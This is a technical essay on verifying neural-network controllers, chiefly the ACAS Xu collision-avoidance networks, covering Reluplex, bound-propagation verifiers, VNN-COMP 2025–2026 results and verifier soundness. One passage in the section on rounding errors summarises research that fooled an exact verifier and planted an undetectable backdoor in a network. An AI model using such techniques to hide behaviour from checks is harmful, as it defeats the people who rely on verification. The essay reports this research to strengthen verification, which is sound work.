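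Having few inputs does help, as it did for the first layer of a VerticalCAS network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the 50 units of its first layer can produce at most 2,369,936 regions. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of units. But that power increases with the number of inputs, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can depend much less on the number of inputs than simply enumerating the regions does. Exact verification is therefore more realistic for a controller with five inputs than for one that takes a camera image.

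### The 45 prototype networks

The developers of the ACAS Xu prototype had trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until loss of vertical separation, τ (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes the other five variables (distance, two angles and two speeds) as inputs.

Sources describe these networks as having six, seven or eight layers, but all three counts refer to the same design. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in total. Sources that give eight layers also count the input and output layers, which contain no ReLUs. Seven is the number of weight matrices, one between each layer and the next.

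The developers had split the controller into small networks for speed, and Kuper and colleagues note that this also made it easier to verify, since each query involves only one network. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver to check than networks with a few wide ones.

### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. They picked two of the networks arbitrarily and posed eight simple queries, each about whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours per query.

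| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi's logs fit the explanation about case splitting. Gurobi quickly solved every query that didn't require splitting and ran out of time on every query that did. Exact arithmetic also slowed the SMT solvers, since it is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. The comparison didn't test how well the solvers prove properties, which requires ruling out every input. All eight queries had the answer "yes", so a solver could stop as soon as it found one suitable input.

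### The ten properties

The main experiment did require such proofs. The times below are totals over all the networks on which the solver finished.

| | Property in plain words | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
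| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | When a nearby intruder comes in from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
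| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the network advises "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the network advises "clear of conflict" (tested after a previous "strong left") | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

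The table covers 171 pairs of a property and a network. Reluplex proved the property for 130 of them, found a counterexample for 36 and timed out on 5. The completed runs took about ten days in total, and later verifiers are much faster on the same properties.

The solver did not have to try all $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns in each network. For property 1, it split about 1.5 million times over 41 networks, or about 37,000 times per network. The deepest chain of nested splits for any property had 69 levels, compared with 300 units in each network.

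The counterexample to property 8 revealed an error in the network, whose output for that input differed from the score table it was trained to imitate. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the fault was in the property. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable. A person therefore still has to judge whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the network or in the property.

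Only Property 7 covers the whole input range of its network, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it. The other properties restrict the inputs, sometimes severely. Property 5 allows distances from 250 to 400 ft, an arc of about 11 degrees and a range of headings less than a third of a degree wide. These ranges and its speed limits leave about six billionths of the network's input space by volume.

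### Small changes to the input

Image classifiers can change their answer after an almost imperceptible change to the input, so Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at a point $x$ if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from $x$ by at most δ in each coordinate. They tested one network at five arbitrary points, with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1 at each point.

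| Point | Largest δ proved robust | Smallest δ with a counterexample | Time for all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 | None found | 2.1 hours |
| 3 | 0.1 | None found | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | 0.1 | None found | 5.7 hours |

Proof time rises steeply with the size of the region. Katz and colleagues report that the proof at point 5 took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about 4 hours for δ = 0.1.

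A counterexample to robustness may not be an error, because a controller that sometimes advises "strong left" and sometimes "clear of conflict" must switch between them somewhere, and points close to that border can't be robust. Results at five points are also weak evidence about the rest of the input space. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness, in which any two nearby inputs must produce similar scores. To check it, the solver must analyze two copies of the network at once, with twice as many ReLU units and no small region to limit the search. They managed this only for small networks.

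### Sanity checks and collisions

The main objection to these results is that all ten properties are open-loop, the kind Julian and Kochenderfer call sanity checks. A network could satisfy all of them and still guide an aircraft into a collision.

Property 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, with the ownship flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder coming toward it at 960 ft/s or more. The aircraft will be within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. If they are already at the same altitude, the proof guarantees that the network will not advise "clear of conflict", but it is too late for any advisory to help. Even an immediate turn at 3 degrees per second would move the ownship only about 12 ft sideways in that time.

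Katz and colleagues claimed that their solver could prove properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, and that this made it promising for real networks. They did not claim to have shown that the aircraft stay apart, but suggested combining the solver with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. In one sentence of their introduction, they say they proved that the system always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. They proved this for only two of the 45 networks, each within a limited range of angles and headings, and their own results for property 2 show that many of the others can rate "clear of conflict" as the worst choice for a distant intruder. Bak and Tran later analyzed the same family of networks together with the motion of the aircraft and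 found it unsafe.

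## Faster verifiers and how far they scale

Reluplex's completed runs on the ACAS Xu networks took about ten days in total. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs have now settled the same ten properties with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The newer programs mostly compute bounds on what the network can output over a whole region, and split the region if the bounds are too loose to decide the property. Reluplex instead repairs one set of values step by step.

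### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to bound a network is interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each unit, layer by layer. In the small network from the Reluplex example,

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The bound is too loose because it combines the case $x = 1$ in one unit with the case $x = -1$ in the other.

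Splitting the input range at zero removes the error, because on each half one unit outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1. Reluplex's split on the first unit had the same effect.

Some of the looseness can be avoided without cutting the input range. Suppose that two units are always on and output $x + 2$ and $x + 1$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Interval bounds put the difference between −1 and 3, although it is always 1. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, avoids this by keeping the bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible, a technique called symbolic intervals. It loses the formula at unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Both units in the earlier small network are unstable, so symbolic intervals also give a bound of 2 until ReluVal halves the input range.

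### Linear relaxation and zonotopes

CROWN, also from 2018, keeps a formula even for unstable units. If a unit's value before the max operation lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. CROWN starts at the output and replaces each unit with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. In the small network, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, so

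$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, and the bound is exact without any split. For the minimum, the lower lines give $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$. Equal slopes give 0, the true minimum, while slopes of 1 and 0 give a looser bound of −1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Relaxation does not always give the exact answer. For example, the maximum of $y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$ on the same range is 0.5, but intervals give an upper bound of 1, and linear relaxation with the best slope gives 0.75. Splitting the range at zero makes the relaxation exact, because $y$ is 0 on the left half and at most $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$ on the right half.

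Zonotopes achieve a similar effect by tracking shared sources of uncertainty. A zonotope writes each value as a center plus multiples of noise terms, each of which lies between −1 and 1. With $x = \varepsilon$, the two units of the first example become

$$0.25 + 0.5\,\varepsilon + 0.25\,\eta_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 - 0.5\,\varepsilon + 0.25\,\eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ cover the error of approximating each ReLU by a line. The $\varepsilon$ terms cancel in the sum, which again lies between 0 and 1. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, both build on zonotopes.

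### Star sets

A star set also has a center and a list of directions, but the coefficients of the directions must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These inequalities make exact computation possible. A linear layer transforms the center and the directions. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the star in two by adding $z \ge 0$ to one copy and $z \le 0$ to the other, where it also sets the unit's output to zero.

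For the small network, the first unit produces one star with $x \ge 0$ and another with $x \le 0$. As in Reluplex's search, this cut also determines whether the second unit is active. Together, the two stars describe exactly what the network can output. If part of a star violates the property, the verifier can trace that part back to the inputs to find every counterexample, not just one.

The number of stars can double at every unstable unit, so tools use the exact method sparingly. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first simulates random inputs to look for a counterexample. It then tries a loose approximation of the reachable set and a tighter one, and computes exact stars only if these fail. The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also combines stars with cruder approximations that take less computation.

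### Branch and bound

Most of the leading tools place their bounds inside the same search:

1. Look for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient toward the worst output.
2. Bound the worst output over the region. If the bound satisfies the property, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, split the region and repeat for each part.

The split can divide the range of an input, as in the examples above, or it can fix an unstable unit as on in one part and off in the other. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, but cutting each of 3,072 inputs once gives $2^{3072}$. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and units on larger ones. Splitting on units always terminates, as it does in Reluplex.

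Fixing a unit also adds a condition that the verifier should use when it computes the bound. Suppose that a branch assumes $x \ge 0$ and the verifier needs an upper bound on $-x$. Over the original range of $x$, from −1 to 1, the bound is 1. In this branch, $\beta x$ is never negative for $\beta \ge 0$, so $-x$ is at most $-x + \beta x$, and the verifier can bound that expression instead. With $\beta = 1$ the bound falls to 0, which is the exact maximum of $-x$ in this branch. β-CROWN searches for good values of $\beta$ for all the fixed units at once. Because it needs no linear program, the calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many regions simultaneously.

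α,β-CROWN, whose current team is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines these ideas. It also uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and passes some smaller networks to an optimization program. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample. On one family of control problems, it reduced the problem size and the running time by more than half.

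NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, builds on Reluplex's approach. It uses bounds to test each branch, but like an SMT solver, it also learns from each contradiction and skips other branches that would lead to it.

### Tree ensembles

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and ends at a leaf with fixed scores. It divides the input space into boxes with constant scores, like a nearest-neighbor table whose cells can have any size. A program can verify a single tree by checking every leaf. An ensemble such as a random forest adds up the scores of many trees, so a property depends on which leaves can occur together. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have $64^{100}$ combinations, though most are impossible because their leaves require contradictory conditions, such as $x < 0$ and $x > 0.5$. Branch and bound works here too. The verifier adds up the worst score that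 each tree can reach within a box and, if the total is too high, splits the box at one of the trees' thresholds. The search always ends because there are finitely many thresholds, but it can take exponential time. The 3-SAT translation for networks also works for ensembles, with one small tree per clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true. It is simpler for trees because a threshold turns every input into true or false.

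### ACAS Xu in 116 seconds

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with more processor cores or one with a GPU. The ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 instances. A limit of 116 seconds per instance keeps the total running time under six hours.

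The table lists the tools by overall rank in the main track, which has 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, so the maximum score is 2,400.

| Tool | Main method | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | Several, with branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 2,278.6 |
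| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds with learning from contradictions | 139 | 44 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 130 | 47 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting inputs and units | 137 | 47 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | Linear relaxation, branch and bound | 133 | 46 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | 80 | 38 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | Linear relaxation without splitting | 54 | 38 | 665.3 |
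| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | 132 | 46 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | Star sets and zonotopes | 139 | 44 | 489.3 |

The table leaves out SobolBox, which evaluates properties from samples and so cannot prove them, and Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in its counterexample output. The overall score also depends on how many benchmarks a tool can read and on penalties for wrong answers, which is why nnenum ranks low despite its result on ACAS Xu.

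The 186 instances took vibecheck about ten minutes in total. On one of the hardest, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and vibecheck 18.1. Newer hardware accounts for part of the gain over Reluplex, but SuperSimple gives an idea of how much the methods matter. It is a baseline that searches for a counterexample, computes one set of bounds and then stops. It solved 92 instances, so about half of the benchmark needs no splitting. The rest were solved with branch and bound.

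The results also fill gaps in the original study. Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming the properties, but the instances appear to be in order, since the pattern of results matches the earlier one. If so, property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Property 7, on which Reluplex also timed out, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The network sometimes advises a strong turn even when vertical separation is large. Properties 3 and 4 each fail on three networks, which must be the three that Katz and colleagues did not test, because Reluplex proved both properties on the other 42.

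### Properties that compare two runs

VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's property language, can describe relations between several networks or several runs of one network. Katz and colleagues had checked one such property, global robustness, only on small networks. The 2026 competition included two relational benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, with 50 instances each and about 100 seconds per instance.

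| Tool | "Isomorphic" benchmark: proved | Counterexamples | "Monotonic" benchmark: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

The organizers have not yet published descriptions of the "isomorphic" and "monotonic" properties, but the names suggest that the isomorphic ones test whether two networks behave alike and the monotonic ones test whether an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. The isomorphic results are more informative, because 46 proofs required bounds on two networks at once. Every monotonic instance was false, so that benchmark tests only how well tools find counterexamples, not how well they prove relations. The tools also differ more on these properties than on the ordinary ACAS Xu properties, where three of them had perfect results.

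### A verifier written by an AI

The runner-up, vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they directed the AI in ordinary language and it wrote the program. Vibecheck combines most of the methods above: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes in the style of α-CROWN, an optimization program, and a GPU-based branch and bound that they think may be new.

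In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, vibecheck 3,108, and third-placed PyRAT 2,679. The leading tools other than vibecheck have years of research behind them. The AI-written vibecheck also finished far ahead of nnenum, the same Stony Brook group's specialist tool, which came eleventh. Most of the methods vibecheck uses were already published, however, so the result is better evidence that AI can implement and combine known methods well than that it found a fundamentally better one.

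### Why the number of parameters misleads

The benchmarks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and the larger networks are not consistently harder:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
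| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN (generated camera images) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The success rates are not strictly comparable because time limits differ and the team that proposed the ViT and CIFAR-100 benchmarks removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. Even so, α,β-CROWN had a lower success rate on transformers with about 70,000 parameters than on a classifier nearly 2,000 times larger. On ViT, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool proved more than 123.

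A parameter is a fixed number that the verifier multiplies by. More parameters make each bound slower to compute, but they do not by themselves create more cases to distinguish. Some parameters add little work. For example, the TLL networks reach 67 million parameters partly because their designers stacked separate computations into one network, which left many weights at zero.

Input dimension matters more, because it determines how large the region is and how well input splitting works. The TLL networks have two inputs and are so easy to explore that SobolBox gave the right answer on all 32 from samples alone. Only inputs that the property allows to vary count toward this dimension. VGGNet-16 has 150,528 inputs, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to vary.

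Unstable units are what force a verifier to approximate or split. ReluSplitter, a benchmark from George Mason University, isolates their effect. It takes a network and a property and produces another network that computes the same function but has more unstable units. The principle is simple. Suppose that a unit's value $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on and outputs $z$. The expression

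$$2 + \mathrm{relu}(z-2) - \mathrm{relu}(2-z)$$

also equals $z$, but both of its units are unstable. The verifier now has two units to bound or split where it had none, although nothing about the controller's behavior has changed. The benchmark mixes original and altered networks, some of them from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT, which had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu instance, solved only 94.

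### Training and the queries that remain hard

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training adds the verifier's bounds to the loss, which pushes the network toward weights that keep those bounds tight. Because training affects how easy a network is to verify, CORA's benchmark uses one architecture with three training methods. Another benchmark in the competition, Challenging Certified Training, shows what remains difficult.

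Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed it, trained six image classifiers in this way. For each one, α,β-CROWN then tried to prove or refute robustness for 10,000 test images, with 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. On four of the networks, which classify small color images from the CIFAR-10 collection, the results were:

| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timeouts |
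|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for larger changes had far fewer timeouts, even though the verifier had to cover a range four times as wide for every pixel. Part of the difference arose because these networks were much less accurate, and a misclassified image counts as a violation immediately. Among correctly classified images, the standard-width network still timed out less often at the larger change (2.3%) than at the smaller one (7.9%). At 2/255, the wide network classified slightly more images correctly than the standard-width network but had twice as many timeouts, so fewer of its answers came with a proof.

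The competition used 60 of these queries and deliberately over-represented the hard ones, taking 18 from the group that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and vibecheck solved 33, including one that α,β-CROWN did not solve and vibecheck refuted in 4.2 seconds.

### The supposed limit of a few thousand neurons

Some papers still say that exact verification works only for small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks and concludes that formal methods are intractable beyond "a few thousand neurons". This is part of its case for statistical certification of AI systems.

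The competition results contradict this as a general rule. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, whose first layer alone has about 3.2 million ReLU units (64 filters at each of 224 × 224 positions). NP-completeness does not imply a maximum size either, because it concerns only the worst case.

A narrower version of the claim is reasonable. Reluplex itself could not have handled a network of that size, and the VGGNet-16 proofs cover small changes to particular images, not the network's behavior on all images. The 2,994 timeouts occurred on networks much smaller than VGGNet-16, even with the strongest available verifier and more than 16 minutes per query. Levy and Perl are also right that these methods need access to the network's weights, which a regulator may not have. If the developer does the checking, neither objection matters much for a controller with five inputs and 300 units.

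### Bounding the probability of a violation

A verifier that finds a counterexample does not tell the developer how often such inputs occur. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute guaranteed limits on the probability that the output is safe, for inputs that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their program divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to classify each as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. The probability of a box is easy to calculate, so

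$$\sum_{\text{safe boxes}} P(\text{box}) \;\le\; P(\text{safe}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} P(\text{box}).$$

For example, suppose $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the small network's output $y = |x|$ is safe up to 1. If the program has shown that the range from −0.9 to 0.9 is safe and that the ranges from −5 to −1.1 and from 1.1 to 5 are unsafe, the probability of a safe output lies between 0.632 and 0.729. The true value is 0.683, and smaller boxes around −1 and 1 would tighten the limits.

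The program always processes the undecided box with the highest probability next. To choose where to cut, it samples points near the border between safe and unsafe outputs and fits a regression tree to them, so that large boxes cover the areas where the output is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The samples affect only where it cuts, and the guarantee depends entirely on CROWN's bounds.

Li and colleagues tested the new method on property 2 with nine ACAS Xu networks. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine. ProbStar, an earlier method based on star sets, left a gap of 0.046 to 0.120 between its lower and upper limits. The new method left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 and was faster on every network, taking between 47 seconds and 6.4 minutes in parallel. The gap shrank because of better lower limits, since ProbStar's upper limits were slightly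 tighter on eight of the nine networks. These figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging the controller, because Li and colleagues describe the property as a ban on advising "clear of conflict", whereas Katz and colleagues' property 2 says that this advisory must not have the worst score.

The number of inputs also limits this approach. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, so in the worst case the program could not classify about two thirds of the probability as safe or unsafe. Even a gap of 0.015 is far larger than the failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour expected of the most critical functions in aviation.

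Sampling avoids the dependence on dimension but provides no guarantee. RoMA, the method Levy and Perl recommend, perturbs an input at random many times and records the highest score of any wrong answer each time. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the right one. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed by less than 1% from an exact count and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. An error of that size is acceptable when failures are common. When they are very rare, the estimate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are few or no samples to check it against.

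Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over samples can stray from the true value, to work out in advance how many samples a threshold of $10^{-9}$ requires. At 99% confidence, the inequality gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18},$$

or 73 years at a billion samples per second. A direct calculation is far less demanding if no sample fails: about 4.6 billion samples without a single failure support the same threshold, provided that their distribution matches the inputs that the controller will meet in flight.

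## Errors in the verifiers themselves

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still report a false property as proved, because its code may contain bugs or round numbers differently from the network it checks. Such errors are hardest to notice when the result is "proved", because running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a claim about infinitely many inputs.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 competition Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, claimed proofs for every instance of a benchmark of small image transformers. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. The competition normally exposes a wrong proof when another tool finds a counterexample, but no participant found one for this benchmark.

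The same doubt applies to ACT's 200 proofs on this benchmark in 2026. They may be correct, but the competition provided no way to check them. The team that proposed the benchmark removed the instances that a standard attack could refute, and warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, numbers above $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 are at least 2 apart. Consider a network with a single ReLU unit:

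$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, exact arithmetic gives $y = x$, so a verifier can prove that $y$ is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum inside the ReLU rounds to 16,777,216, and the network outputs 0 for all these inputs.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to mislead MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer optimization. They built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what MIPVerify computed. They also showed how to insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the output, into any network without the verifier detecting it. Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected that others were possible. They concluded that exact verification has to account for every detail of the network's computation,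 including the order of additions. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

These networks were designed to make verifiers give wrong results. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny, so they can invalidate a proof only if the property holds by a tiny margin. Collision-avoidance networks can have such margins because the best and second-best advisories have almost equal scores in many states.

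A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. According to the tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Its team entered the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU, so this guarantee may not cover all its results there. α,β-CROWN can use 64-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors much smaller but does not eliminate them. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within its computed bounds. This can expose a wrong bound whatever the cause, but only if a sample produces a value outside it.

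### Hidden counterexamples and known answers

To catch wrong proofs, testers need properties that they know to be false but that verifiers cannot easily refute. Zhou and colleagues create them by training image classifiers with planted counterexamples:

1. For half of the test inputs, they choose a random point within the allowed perturbation and assign it a wrong class. The other half get no planted point, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.
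2. They train the network to give the wrong class at the planted points and the right class at the points that an attack program finds during training.
3. They discard an instance if a stronger attack finds a counterexample, or if the planted point did not become one.

The two training goals conflict because attacks find a planted point more easily when the wrong class wins there by a large margin. The loss therefore stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches a set value. Training against only the latest attack also tended to make the network vulnerable to earlier ones again, so each round includes attacks from several recent rounds.

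The resulting benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, tests verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. It consists of 100 logic formulas translated into ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Only half of the formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can reveal both wrong proofs and wrong refutations. The formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave correct results on all 100 instances.

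Passing these tests is limited evidence, because the networks are synthetic and a bug may appear only with other kinds of layer or property.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

An incorrect result costs 150 points, as much as 15 correct ones earn. The published counts combine wrong proofs with claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample. Only a wrong proof can make a dangerous controller look safe. The totals for the main track are:

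| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classifiers | Mostly invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench | Unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 1 on ACAS Xu, 3 elsewhere | Unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images, 3 on ACAS Xu | At least 2 invalid counterexamples |
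| SobolBox | 2 | Generated camera images | Probably wrong "proved" answers, which it bases on samples |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Unclear |

The other five tools, including the AI-written vibecheck, had none.

The bug in Agate's counterexample output explains most of its errors, since the competition accepted none of its counterexamples. ACT correctly refuted 46 of the 47 false ACAS Xu properties, so at most one of its three incorrect results there can be a wrong proof.

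NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for at least seven of the eight properties involved. NeuralSAT therefore either claimed to prove false properties or returned invalid counterexamples for them, and the published tables do not show which.

The penalty can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT correctly settled 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances and still scored zero on that benchmark. On SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, α,β-CROWN settled 59 of 60 instances, but its one incorrect result put it behind vibecheck, which settled 53.

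Some wrong proofs may also have gone undetected, because a "proved" answer counts as incorrect only if someone finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for nine "proved" answers on the benchmark of generated camera images, including at least one for a property that α,β-CROWN could not prove.

The ACAS Xu results are much better supported. Five tools proved the same 139 properties, and the remaining properties have valid counterexamples. Bugs in five programs that use different methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong proof. Their agreement is weaker evidence against rounding errors, because several of them may assume exact arithmetic.

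### Counterexamples within a tolerance

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting a counterexample even if it missed the property's constraints by a small tolerance, but this changed the problem. Suppose a network computes $y = x$ for inputs from 0 to 1, and the property, which is true, is that $y$ stays below 1.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit $x = 1.0001$, just outside the allowed range, as a counterexample. Under the rules, both this answer and another tool's proof of the property could then count as correct.

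In 2026, the organizers stopped applying any tolerance to the input. They run the network on each submitted input with fixed versions of the software and sort the results into three groups:

| Submitted input | Output in the organizers' run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the allowed region | Violates the property | Full points, and any tool that "proved" the property gets a penalty |
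| Exactly within the allowed region | Within 0.0001 of a violation | Full points, but no penalty for other tools |
| Anything else | – | Incorrect result |

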